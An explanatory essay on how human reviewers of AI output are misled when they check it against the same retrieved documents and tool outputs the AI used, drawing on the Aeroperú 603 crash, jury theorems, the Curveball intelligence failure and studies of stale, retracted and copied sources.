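# Human reviewers who check AI work using only the documents and tool outputs the AI used

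## What does a reviewer of AI work see, and how did shared instruments mislead a flight crew?

People who use AI systems for serious work often check the output before they act on it. A lawyer reads a memo before filing it, for example, and a programmer reads code before merging it. The reviewer is the person who decides whether to accept the AI's work.

Reviewers usually get an AI system's output along with some of the material behind it, such as the web pages it cited, the result of a test it ran or a log of its steps. Comparing the output with that material catches many mistakes, but the check is only as reliable as the material. If a cited page contains an error, the AI may copy it, and a reviewer who opens the same page will find the error there and take it as confirmation. Pilots face a similar danger when they and the aircraft's automatic systems take their altitude from the same blocked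 sensor. In 1996 this led to the crash of an airliner off the coast of Peru, which killed everyone on board.

### How an AI system's answer comes about

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, produces text by continuing the text it already has. On its own, it answers from what it learned in training. For factual work, developers usually connect it to a search program. The model turns the user's question into a search query, and the search program searches the web or a company's files and returns pages, files or passages, called the retrieved documents. The software adds these to the text the model is working from, next to the question, and the model then writes its answer, usually with citations. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

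Tools work in much the same way. The model writes a command, perhaps to run software tests or to total last quarter's sales from a database. Another program runs the command, and the result, called the tool output, goes back into the model's text. An AI agent is a system that repeats this loop many times, choosing each step based on the last result, and a long task can leave a record of hundreds of steps. The trace is the record that the reviewer sees, consisting of actions, summaries, screenshots and citations.

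The reviewer receives an answer, some links and perhaps a trace. The search program may have returned ten pages out of thousands, and the model may have cited two of them. Nothing on the reviewer's screen shows what the other pages would have added. What the reviewer does see came through the same channel that supplied the model. The retrieved documents, tool outputs and trace that both the AI and the reviewer rely on are their shared material.

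Mistakes in the work can be reasoning errors or source errors. A reasoning error occurs when the AI mishandles correct material, for example by misreading a passage or miscalculating a total. A source error is a fault in the shared material itself, which the AI may have used faithfully.

In an invented example, a caseworker at a tenants' charity asks an AI system how long a tenant has to appeal against a housing decision. The system finds the figure of 28 days on the council's web page and gives that answer with a link. The caseworker opens the link, sees the same figure and approves the letter. But the council shortened the period to 21 days in April, and nobody updated the page. The tenant appeals on day 25 and loses the right to be heard.

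The answer in that letter was supported (the documents contained the claim) but not correct (the claim was false). An answer can also be correct but unsupported. If the system had answered "21 days" from some trace of the new rule in its training data while linking to the old page, a careful caseworker would probably have changed the answer to 28. If the system had instead misread the page and written "18 days", that would have been a reasoning error, and the caseworker would have found it by opening the link.

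The caseworker could have settled the matter by reading the text of the amended rule. A phone call to the appeals office would also have worked, unless the clerk answered by reading out the council's web page. Another advice site would carry the same mistake if its editors had copied their figure from that page. An independent reference is information about the same question that would not have been wrong merely because the shared material was wrong. Whether a different website or person provides one depends on where their information comes from.

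Safety engineers worry about the same problem when they install duplicate equipment. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail in the same year is one in a million. But if both draw power from one cable that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, the pair will fail about once in 10,000 years, a hundred times as often. A third pump on the same cable would hardly help. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards because they all depend on the same thing.

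### Aeroperú flight 603

Aeroperú flight 603, a Boeing 757 with 61 passengers and 9 crew, left Lima for Santiago at 12:42 a.m. on 2 October 1996. It crashed into the Pacific 29 minutes later, killing everyone on board.

An airliner of this type calculates its altitude and airspeed from air pressure. Static ports, small openings flush with the fuselage, admit the surrounding air, whose pressure falls as the aircraft climbs. Pitot tubes face forward and catch the oncoming air. The aircraft calculates altitude from the static pressure alone and airspeed from the difference between the pitot and static pressures, so a fault at the static ports makes both readings wrong.

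Before the flight, maintenance workers had polished the lower front fuselage and taped over the static ports to keep the polish out, but they did not remove all the tape. The pilot James Albright notes in *Case study AeroPerú 603* that the ports sit about 15 feet above the ground and that the tape was the same colour as the metal around it. The staff who handed the aircraft to the captain missed the tape, and so did he when he walked round the aircraft before departure.

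The 757 appeared to have redundant instruments, with three sets of airspeed and altitude indicators. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigation, described them six weeks after the crash in *Safety Recommendation A-96-141* (1996). The captain's and first officer's sets had separate computers, fed from separate pitot probes and static ports, and the standby set had its own probe and ports. Investigators found tape on all three left-hand static ports but had not recovered the right-hand side. The safety researcher Peter Ladkin pointed out that blocking the left-hand ports alone would degrade the data in all three systems, because each drew on both sides of the aircraft. He called this a common failure mode of the two main systems and the backup.

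The NTSB judged that the recorded readings were consistent with a partial blockage, with some air leaking past the tape. Pressure behind a leaky seal lags behind the pressure outside, so altitude and airspeed read too low in a climb and too high in a descent. But Albright could not work out from the surviving evidence why the indicated airspeed at one point fell to zero and then came back.

Seconds after take-off, the first officer announced that all the altimeters were stuck, and a windshear warning sounded three times in calm air. The pilots declared an emergency and turned to their only apparent outside source, the air traffic controller in Lima. At 00:46 the first officer asked him to confirm that they were at 4,000 feet, and the controller confirmed it.

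His confirmation was worth nothing. The controller's screen did not measure the aircraft's height. It displayed the altitude that the aircraft's own transponder transmitted, and the transponder took that altitude from the same air data that drove the altimeters. In asking Lima, the crew were checking a number against a copy of itself. The controller's speed figure was another matter, since it came from the movement of the aircraft's radar echo across the screen and owed nothing to the static ports. In the cockpit transcript that Albright goes through, the two kinds of figure behave quite differently:

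| Time | Altitude in the cockpit (feet) | Altitude from the controller (feet) | Airspeed in the cockpit (knots) | Ground speed from the controller (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:46 | 4,000 | 4,000 | – | – |
| 00:51 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 230 | 310 |
| 00:56 | – | – | 350 | 320 |
| 00:58 | – | 10,700 | 350 | 280 |
| 01:10 | 9,700 | 9,700 | 370 | – |

The altitudes match whenever both are on record, but the speeds never do. The cockpit speed reading is too low after the climb and too high during the descent, as expected from the NTSB's account of the blockage.

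Ground speed and indicated airspeed are different quantities, so some gap is normal. In thin air an airspeed indicator reads below the true speed, and a tailwind adds to ground speed, so a pilot could explain much of the difference at 00:51. The crew also believed then that they had solved the problem. They had switched to an alternate source of air data, the speed indications had returned, and both pilots said they were now all right. The figures at 00:58 are much harder to reconcile. An aircraft at about 10,700 feet with a correct indicated airspeed of 350 knots would need a headwind of well over 100 knots to have a ground speed of 280. The captain answered the controller's report with "perfect". The first officer objected over the radio that their indicated speed was 350.

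By then the crew had reduced the engines to idle and extended the speed brakes, because the instruments showed them going too fast. A stall warning then began while an overspeed warning was already sounding. AVweb's *Aeroperu 603 (Boeing 757)* lists the overspeed warning as continuing until the recording ended. An aircraft cannot be much too fast and much too slow at once, so one warning had to be false. It was the overspeed warning, which relied on the corrupted airspeed. The stall warning was genuine, and relied on vanes that sense the angle of the airflow over the aircraft. The first officer said that they were stalling, but the captain insisted that they were not and called the warning "fictitious".

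The aircraft had one more independent instrument, a radio altimeter, which sends a radio wave downwards and times the echo. It needs no static port, and it drives the ground proximity warning. Tests after the accident found the radio altimeters, the stall protection and the ground proximity system in normal working order, according to SKYbrary's *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*. Starting at 01:02, more than eight minutes before the aircraft first hit the water, a mechanical voice called "too low, terrain" 22 times in 45 seconds. The controller told the crew they were at 10,000 feet, over the sea. The first officer radioed back that they had a terrain alarm and were supposed to be at 10,000 feet.

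The pilots did not believe the terrain warning because they had heard false alarms since take-off, and the controller had just given an altitude at which the warning made no sense. Albright adds that they were over the ocean and seem to have assumed that a terrain warning could not sound there. It can, because the relevant part of the system responds to height above any surface, including water. While preparing his case study, Albright asked three AI systems whether the warning could sound over water. All three said it could not, but the manufacturer's manual showed that it could. This was a single question, and he does not name the systems, but the manual gave him an independent check, as the radio altimeter could have done for the crew.

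In the last exchange, at 01:10, the first officer asked for the altitude again and the controller gave 9,700 feet. The controller then asked what altitude the crew had on board, and the first officer answered 9,700. Each man was checking his number against another copy of the same false number. The left wing hit the water about forty seconds after the controller's reply. The aircraft climbed briefly, rolled over and crashed, with the captain's display still showing about 9,500 feet.

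The official report by Peru's Accident Investigation Board supports most of this chain of events. It attributes the accident to the tape, which the maintenance staff did not remove and the captain did not detect during his inspection. In a passage that Albright quotes, the board says repeated warnings about the rudder and speed-trim systems overwhelmed the pilots, who ended up "not paying attention to those alarms which are genuine". The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-23A N52AW, Wednesday 2 October 1996* reproduces the board's list of contributing causes, which includes the captain's failure to follow the ground-proximity procedure or to notice the radio altimeters, and the first officer's failure to insist more strongly. Albright finds little analysis in the English version of the report, and the account given here of the transponder's part is his, based on the recording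 and on how transponders work.

The transponder trap still exists in later aircraft. In March 2025 the crew of a small Cessna business jet, flying from Limoges to Paris with two passengers, saw their two altitude displays disagree. They asked a controller, who had them at 18,000 feet, the same as the captain's display. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, later found that the aircraft had been at about 15,650 feet by satellite positioning. According to the BEA's *Preliminary report concerning the Serious incident to the CESSNA Citation 525 CJ1* (2025), the captain also looked for a satellite altitude on the navigation unit but read a pressure altitude by mistake. The pilots compared their climb time with the estimate as well. They concluded that the co-pilot's display was faulty and switched both displays to the computer that was wrong. About half an hour later, with the instruments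 showing 9,000 feet, a terrain warning that used the radio altimeter went off roughly 700 feet above the ground. This time the captain believed it, disconnected the autopilot and flew visually. Nobody was hurt. When the crew asked for their level again, the controller warned them not to use his figure because it came from their own transponder.

### Two pilots, two sources

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Instrument systems* (2024), section 25.1333 of Title 14, requires large aircraft to have a way to run the first pilot's required instruments from systems independent of those at the other crew stations. One display of attitude, direction, airspeed and altitude must also remain available, without any action by the crew, after any single failure or any combination of failures that the designers have not shown to be extremely improbable. When the two pilots' instruments use independent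 systems, the pilots can compare readings and discover a fault that neither would see alone.

The 757 had separate systems of this kind, but a single polishing job defeated all of them. The French jet had them too, and they worked to the extent that the displays disagreed, but the crew settled the disagreement with a reference that only looked independent. After the Peruvian crash, the NTSB focused on the source of the readings, asking the Federal Aviation Administration to require standardised, highly conspicuous covers with warning flags for static ports, so that somebody would notice a blocked port before take-off.

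Reviewers of AI work have no built-in equivalent of section 25.1333. A reviewer who judges an answer by opening the AI's own citations is in much the same position as the first officer asking Lima for his altitude, with the retrieved documents and tool outputs in place of the static ports. An independent reference, like the radar speed or the radio altimeter, helps only if someone looks at it and is prepared to believe it. If the comparison holds, reading the same material more carefully should do little to catch source errors, while even a rough figure from elsewhere could expose them. How much that matters depends on what share of an AI system's errors are source errors, and the comparison may fail for questions whose answers no instrument can measure directly.

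## Which errors can a reviewer find in the AI's own material, and which stay hidden?

Suppose a clinic has a guideline, last revised in 2021, that sets the dose of a blood-thinning drug at 10 mg a day for patients with weak kidneys. In 2025 a trial finds that these patients bleed less on half as much and have no more clots, and the national specialist society lowers its recommended dose to 5 mg. Nobody at the clinic updates the guideline. A doctor there asks an AI system to draft a treatment plan. The system finds the guideline and writes "10 mg a day", with a link, and the doctor has to decide whether to sign. (The clinic, the drug and the trial are all invented.)

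### From the trial to the doctor's screen

The trial's result can reach the doctor only through the document, the search result and the AI's answer. An error can enter at any of these steps, and some errors leave much clearer traces than others.

In this case the document itself is wrong. The doctor could notice a misprint, if the guideline gave 10 g instead of 10 mg, or a table that contradicted the paragraph beneath it. She could also notice the guideline's date. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes clinical guidelines as long documents that can go out of date between revisions several years apart. But an old date is weak evidence of an error, because much of what the clinic wrote down in 2021 is still right. Footnotes don't help either, because if the guideline cites the original trial of the 10 mg dose, she can look it up and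 find that it is real and supports the dose. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) says that an outdated recommendation in an AI answer is harder to detect when it comes with evidence that was valid under earlier standards.

A reviewer needs to know when a guideline stopped applying, and she can't learn that from its publication date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) took 50 recommendations that official sources had later reversed. They showed language models the old document for each one twice, once with a question dated before the reversal and once with a question dated after it. With only the dates to go on, the models barely changed their answers. When the prompt stated when the old advice had ceased to apply, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in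 47 or 50, depending on the format. The experiment had no human readers, but a person with only the same document and dates would also not know when the advice stopped applying.

The search program can also cause errors when every document is accurate. Say the clinic did issue a bulletin in 2025 with the new dose, but the bulletin used the drug's brand name while the doctor's question used the chemical name. The search may then return the old guideline and miss the bulletin. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, for which they built a question-answering system and sorted its mistakes. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system missed the passage explaining that the country faces the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form. That passage referred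 only to "the country", and the search program scored it as irrelevant. The system instead gave a vague answer about geography and climate, based on a passage that mentioned the country's location.

Faults of this kind were common in that system. It got 832 questions wrong on one set of 3,108 English questions, and an automatic classifier attributed 560 of those errors to the steps before the model began writing, in which the system cuts documents into passages, searches them, and ranks the results. The classifier agreed with human annotators on which step was at fault only 58% of the time. The annotators reviewed 377 wrong answers and attributed about three quarters of them to the earlier steps, a higher share than the classifier did.

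Some of these omissions are easy to see, such as when an answer covers only one of the two companies in the question, but others leave no trace on the doctor's screen. Both kinds count as source errors, even if nobody wrote anything false. Leung and colleagues deliberately left faults in the documents out of their classification, so their figures don't show how often a system accurately repeats false information from a document.

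The AI then writes the answer. If it takes the dose from the row for patients with healthy kidneys, it has made a reasoning error that the doctor can find by reading the table.

The AI may have learned the 5 mg dose in training, independently of the clinic's guideline, so a conflict between the two would have been a useful warning. But models often abandon what they learned in training when a document contradicts it. When Ahmed and colleagues added a single outdated document to 83 medical questions that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly unaided, 74 of the answers became wrong. In a separate test on two open models, outdated documents overturned 30% and 37% of correct answers when the prompt contained no instruction to trust them, and 66% and 75% when it explicitly instructed the models to follow the document. The doctor sees only the final answer, so she never learns that the AI would have written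 5 mg without the guideline.

Finally, the doctor finds 10 mg in both the plan and the guideline, just as the caseworker found 28 days in both the letter and the council's page.

A reviewer may miss a fault even when it is visible in the material. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) reports a test in which two AI verifiers judged files of evidence about work on computer networks. The experimenters had planted one visible defect in each of 24 files, using four kinds of defect, such as an outdated snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. Both verifiers accepted all 24 files. A simple program with rules for the four kinds of defect rejected all of them, so the files contained enough evidence to find the defects.

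### Counting what gets through

A small model shows how much these differences matter. Let r be the share of answers that contain a reasoning error and s the share that contain a source error, and suppose no answer has both. Let u be the share of source errors that nothing on the page betrays. Every other error is visible, and a reviewer catches a visible error with probability d. There are n reviewers, each working alone, and the answer fails if any of them objects. The share of all answers that are wrong and still get through is

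(r + s(1 − u))(1 − d)ⁿ + su

The first term covers the visible errors. Each reviewer misses a fraction 1 − d of them, so each extra reviewer multiplies what is left by 1 − d. The second term, su, covers the hidden errors and doesn't depend on n.

With illustrative values of r = 4%, s = 2%, u = 0.9 and d = 0.8, 1,000 answers contain 40 reasoning errors and 20 source errors. (The system that Leung and colleagues tested was wrong far more often, though on hard questions.) Of the source errors, 18 are hidden and 2 are visible, so 42 errors are visible in all. One reviewer misses about 8 of the visible errors and all 18 hidden ones, for a total of about 26. A second reviewer reduces the 8 to fewer than 2 and the total to about 20, but adding more reviewers can't bring the total below 18.

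If every error were equally visible, one reviewer would miss 12 of the 60 errors on average, and two would miss 2.4. The true figure is about twice that with one reviewer and about eight times that with two, so the underestimate grows as the clinic adds reviewers.

Now suppose that one reviewer reads the answers as before, and someone also looks up each dose in the specialist society's current list. Say this independent check finds 60% of the source errors, whether or not the reviewer could have seen them. The reviewer leaves 8 reasoning errors and 18.4 source errors. The check removes about 11 of the source errors, leaving about 15 errors in total. Adding a second reviewer removed fewer than 7 errors, so the check helps more even though it finds no reasoning errors.

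The reviewer's overall accuracy would reveal little of the problem. If she never rejects a correct answer, her verdicts are right 97% of the time, but approving everything unread would be right 94% of the time, because 940 of the answers are correct. The share of wrong answers she accepts is more informative. It is 44% overall and 92% for source errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring this rate for automated checkers, since overall accuracy can hide a high value, and adds that a judge is most valuable when it reads evidence the worker did not use.

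As models improve, hidden errors will make up a larger share of the errors reviewers miss. If the AI misreads its documents a quarter as often, and r falls to 1%, a single reviewer still misses about 20 errors in 1,000, and 18 of them are hidden.

The formula overstates the reviewers' performance in two ways. It leaves out correct answers that they wrongly reject, and it treats reviewers as independent on visible errors, although people with the same habits tend to overlook the same things. The overlap is large among AI reviewers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured it for ten AI judges comparing pairs of answers and found an average correlation of 0.206 between their errors. With a correlation of ρ, n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, or about 3.5 for these ten. That number approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so a thousand such judges would be equivalent to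 fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss in another panel. If the clinic's two reviewers overlap like this, the true figure for two is between 20 and 26.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, tested the central prediction directly, with small AI models as the reviewers. AI agents proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing a database, and an action went ahead only if two verdicts both approved it. The experimenters varied whether the second verdict came from a different model and whether it rested on an independent source of data. These are the shares of 849 unsafe proposals that got through:

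| | Second verdict from the same model | Second verdict from a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Same source of data | 74.2% | 62.9% |
| Independent source | 33.3% | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced approvals of unsafe proposals much more than changing the model did. The difference was largest when the shared source was out of date. Two different models reading that source approved 81.7% of the unsafe proposals, compared with 7.3% when one of them read the independent source. When all the sources had degraded together, the arrangement with the independent source still approved 41.4%.

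The experimenters also tried the idea on questions about financial tables, where it failed. One model rejected every answer. The other approved 17% of the unsafe answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an independent source matters only once the verifier is competent to use it. The 60% in the clinic's example therefore depends on the verifier as well as the source.

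### Condorcet's jury and a jury with one body of evidence

The belief that more reviewers mean fewer mistakes has a mathematical basis. In 1785 Condorcet considered a jury choosing between two verdicts. If each juror has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and the jurors' votes are independent given the correct verdict, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the jury and approaches certainty. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth, so over enough tosses the correct side will almost certainly come up more often.

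*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses this result to explain why at least two people should screen each paper for a systematic review. It also warns that AI models share so much training data that their errors are probably correlated.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real juries don't meet Condorcet's independence condition, which requires each juror to have their own access to the facts, as if each had seen the crime scene from a different angle. Jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence, so if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene, it misleads all of them. An observer who knew that the defendant was guilty and saw ten jurors vote to acquit would infer that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. Under Condorcet's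 assumption, the first ten votes would not change what the observer expected from the eleventh.

Their model rests on three assumptions. The votes depend on the true state of the world only through the evidence. Given the evidence, the votes are independent of one another. For any body of evidence, each juror has a better than even chance of reading it as an ideal observer would. An ideal observer interprets the evidence as well as possible but does not know the truth.

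The theorem shows that, as the jury grows, the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1, while the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The proof applies Condorcet's coin-tossing argument to the reading of the evidence, where it works, and then averages over the bodies of evidence that the world might have produced. Adding jurors does not help when the evidence is misleading.

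Here is what happens when each juror has an 80% chance of being right in Condorcet's model, and an 80% chance of reading the evidence correctly in Dietrich and List's, where the evidence also misleads one time in ten:

| Jurors | Majority right, independent jurors | Majority right, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 74% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% |
| 11 | 99% | 89% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% |

Unanimity doesn't help much either. With these figures, if guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, a unanimous guilty vote from a vast jury would make guilt 90% likely. A court that required a probability of guilt above 95% could never convict. Dietrich and List point out that even ten million jurors would not be enough in such a case.

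The clinic's reviewers follow a different rule, under which one objection stops a plan. But the limit still applies because it comes from the evidence, not the voting rule, and the probability of misleading evidence plays the same role as the term su. The ideal reading of the 2021 guideline is 10 mg, which is the wrong dose, so the more competently the doctors read it, the more reliably they agree on that dose.

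Later work extends the result beyond evidence in the narrow sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a version in which jurors are usually, but not always, competent given all the influences they share. Larger groups still do better, but however large a group gets, it can be at most "as good as the facts".

### What an expert already knows

One objection to comparing doctors with jurors is that clinics hire doctors for what they learned elsewhere, while courts forbid jurors to use such knowledge. A doctor who remembers the 2025 trial will question "10 mg" even if the guideline fully supports it.

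The objection is right, and in Dietrich and List's terms it breaks their first assumption. Her knowledge is a second path from the world to her vote that does not pass through the guideline, so their limit no longer holds for her. In the formula, her knowledge lowers u, because an error that nothing on the page would betray to a stranger is plain to her. The table shows how many errors get through in 1,000 answers at different values of u, with everything else as before:

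| Reviewers | u = 0.9 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.2 | u = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 | 20.0 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 19.7 | 12.0 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 18.3 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| No limit | 18 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

One reviewer who knows enough to recognise half of the source errors does about as well as two reviewers who know little. To match the look-up in the society's list, a lone reviewer would need a u of about 0.2, which means knowing enough to recognise four out of five source errors from memory. Care affects d instead, so a reviewer who reads flawlessly but knows nothing beyond the page still misses 18 errors.

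The value of an expert depends on how low u is for the errors that actually occur, and u may often be higher than her general competence suggests. Her knowledge may come from the same place as the error. If she trained at this clinic and learned the dose from this guideline, her memory of 10 mg is another copy of it, much as the controller's altitude for Aeroperú 603 was another copy of the crew's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared concepts and methods, along with shared evidence, among the common causes that make people err together. Recent changes are also the most likely to make a document wrong without anyone noticing, and an expert is least likely to have heard about them. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* notes that physicians find it hard to keep up with guidelines because there are so many, they are updated often,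 and time is short.

The lower rows of the table assume that all the reviewers recognise the same source errors, as two doctors with the same training might. If the clinic instead pairs the doctor with a pharmacist who reads the drug regulator's safety notices, the pharmacist may recognise errors that the doctor can't, and u falls further for the two of them together. This reduction comes from what the pharmacist has read elsewhere, and a statistical test can show whether reviewers add information of this kind.

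## How do retrieved documents mislead the AI and its reviewer together?

The clinic's 2021 guideline was once right, and it misled the AI and the doctor because nobody had replaced it. A document can also mislead them when a journal has withdrawn the study it reports, when several websites have copied one claim, when another AI system wrote the page, or when somebody published it to deceive. In each case the text can look sound to anyone who sees nothing else.

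### Lapsed guidance and withdrawn studies

Old documents keep turning up because search programs mostly rank by meaning. The program converts each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages about the same subject, and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions match a question about the time limit almost equally well, so the program can't determine which one is in force without other information about time. The paper also cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks successive versions of documents. In a test on changing documents, it answered 90% of the questions correctly, against 58% for an ordinary system.

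Outdated documents also mislead models outside medicine. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 official reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. They gave four open models an outdated document for each question and told them to follow it. Depending on the model and the field, 17% to 91% of the answers that the models had got right without a document became wrong. The rates were highest in medicine and lowest in software. When the document was current, the models followed it 97% to 100% of the time, which suggests that they relied on the document whether or not it was current.

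The same researchers tried a search step that prioritised recent documents. With accurate dates, it reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make it prioritise the outdated document. A notice that the guideline had lapsed would have warned the doctor, but the clinic's file had none.

Retracted research has the same weakness. When a journal retracts a paper, it tells readers not to rely on it any longer, but copies made earlier don't change. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a large collection of scientific text for training AI models, and estimated that about one in three was there. For 115 of a sample of 145 of those, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. peS2o is not a search index, but an index built from stored copies could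 have the same gap. The missing information was easy to find elsewhere. OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, flagged as retracted 392 of the 397 papers it listed from another sample of retracted work.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) reports a test of nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers, run between June and September 2025. Each tool answered five questions about each paper. Two asked for an overview of the topic and its relevant articles, one asked for a summary of the paper, and two asked whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for 8 papers. Three tools sold specifically for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not answer all five correctly for any paper. Depending on the tool, the topic overviews included retracted papers without a warning for 2 to 8 of the 15 topics.

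The sample was only fifteen papers, ten of them among the most cited retracted papers, and newer tools may do better. But the models' own memory offers little protection. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models wrongly described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted.

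A reviewer who follows the citation to the publisher's page will usually find the notice, but one who opens a stored PDF will see the methods, the results and the sentence the AI quoted, all as first published.

### Curveball's hundred reports

A reviewer who distrusts a single page may feel safer with five that agree. US intelligence agencies made a serious mistake of this kind before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their joint assessment for the government, the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Much of that confidence came from reports that Iraq was making them in mobile factories. The WMD Commission (2005), which the US president set up to examine intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, traced those reports to their origin.

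Nearly all the American intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons factories came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him and would not give the Americans direct access. It passed its notes to Defense HUMINT, a US military intelligence service, which sent almost 100 reports to other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate attributed its information on the factories to multiple sources. One senior CIA officer heard serious doubts about Curveball that autumn but thought them "no big deal", because he assumed that other evidence supported the case. He later told a presidential commission that he could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

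Three other people had described mobile facilities, in one report each. One took back his account in October 2003. Another had come through an Iraqi exile group, and in May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a notice that he was a fabricator. But Defense HUMINT failed to recall his report, which analysts began using again in July, much as an AI tool may cite a paper years after its retraction. So about 103 reports supported the claim, but they came from only four people. One of them had already been discredited, and another had supplied almost all the detail.

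The analysts checked Curveball's reports and found them detailed, technically accurate and plausible in light of earlier intelligence. The WMD Commission points out that analysts can judge only whether an account is consistent, feasible and credible given the source's claimed access. Someone closer to the source has to establish who he is and whether he could have seen what he describes. Defense HUMINT regarded itself as a "conduit" and left all the checking to the analysts.

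Independent images of one site showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used. The analysts set this evidence aside, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. After the invasion, troops found two suspicious trailers, and Curveball said that components in photographs of them resembled those he had described. Investigators later examined the trailers and concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA declared Curveball's reports fabricated and recalled them in May 2004.

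### How copies become confirmations, and how to count them

Copying is routine in the news and need not involve any intent to deceive. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019. Their software linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample covered only about 28% of the collection and so missed many copies. Of 150 linked pairs that they labelled with help from an AI assistant, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated pieces and 27 had been matched on shared boilerplate, such as login pages.

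They then tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They wrote false claims about invented people, so that the models could know nothing about them, and attributed the reports to invented outlets. These are the shares of 80 false claims that each model accepted as true:

| Model | One report | Three identical reports, three outlets | The same three, with a note that they are one source |
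|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama and phi4, accepted far more claims after seeing three copies and ignored the note. With ten copies, their acceptance fell back to 44% and 50%, so it didn't simply rise with the number of copies. Acceptance also depended on the variety of outlets. When the three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note well, but it accepted every claim that came in three differently worded reports, and still accepted 36% when a note described them as rewrites of one story. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the reports were their only way to tell true from false.

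Newer models may discount copies better than these, but other work also suggests that repetition sways models. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that, when the retrieved passages did not conflict, models strictly favoured paraphrases of one piece of evidence over independent pieces. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites an experiment in which word-for-word repetition from one source swayed models as strongly as real agreement among several sources.

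A better method is to count the origins of the evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a rule for AI models that grade the work of search agents. The grader traces each cited source's support for the main claim back to its origin, the evidence root. Sources with the same root count once. A page that only summarises what "multiple outlets report" has no root of its own, so the grader counts it under whatever it summarises. The answer passes if its sources have at least two distinct roots.

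Suppose an AI system reports that a planned tram line will cost £40 million and cites five pages. Two are local newspapers that ran the same agency story, the third is a business site summarising press coverage, and the fourth is a blog that links to one of the newspapers. The agency took its figure from the tram operator's press release, so all four pages trace back to the operator. The fifth page, a report by the city's auditors, is a second independent source only if the auditors made their own estimate. If they copied the operator's figure into a table, all five links lead the reviewer to the operator's estimate for its own project.

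A page often contains clues to its root, such as an agency credit, the phrase "according to the operator", or a quotation that appears word for word elsewhere. A page that gives no origin for its figure shouldn't count as a separate root, because the reviewer can't tell whether it is one. Even two real roots can mislead if the parties behind them agree on the same falsehood without copying each other. Metales and colleagues call this an open problem.

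Removing copies before the model reads anything also helps. In a further test, claims were inserted into a stream of 15,084 real articles, and the models saw only one report from each group of copies. The share of lies that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 points.

### Machine-written pages

Language models make copying harder to spot because they can reword an article in seconds. Metales and colleagues' software still recognised 92% of news stories after the researchers trimmed them as a newspaper editor might, but it recognised none of the same 200 stories after three language models reworded them.

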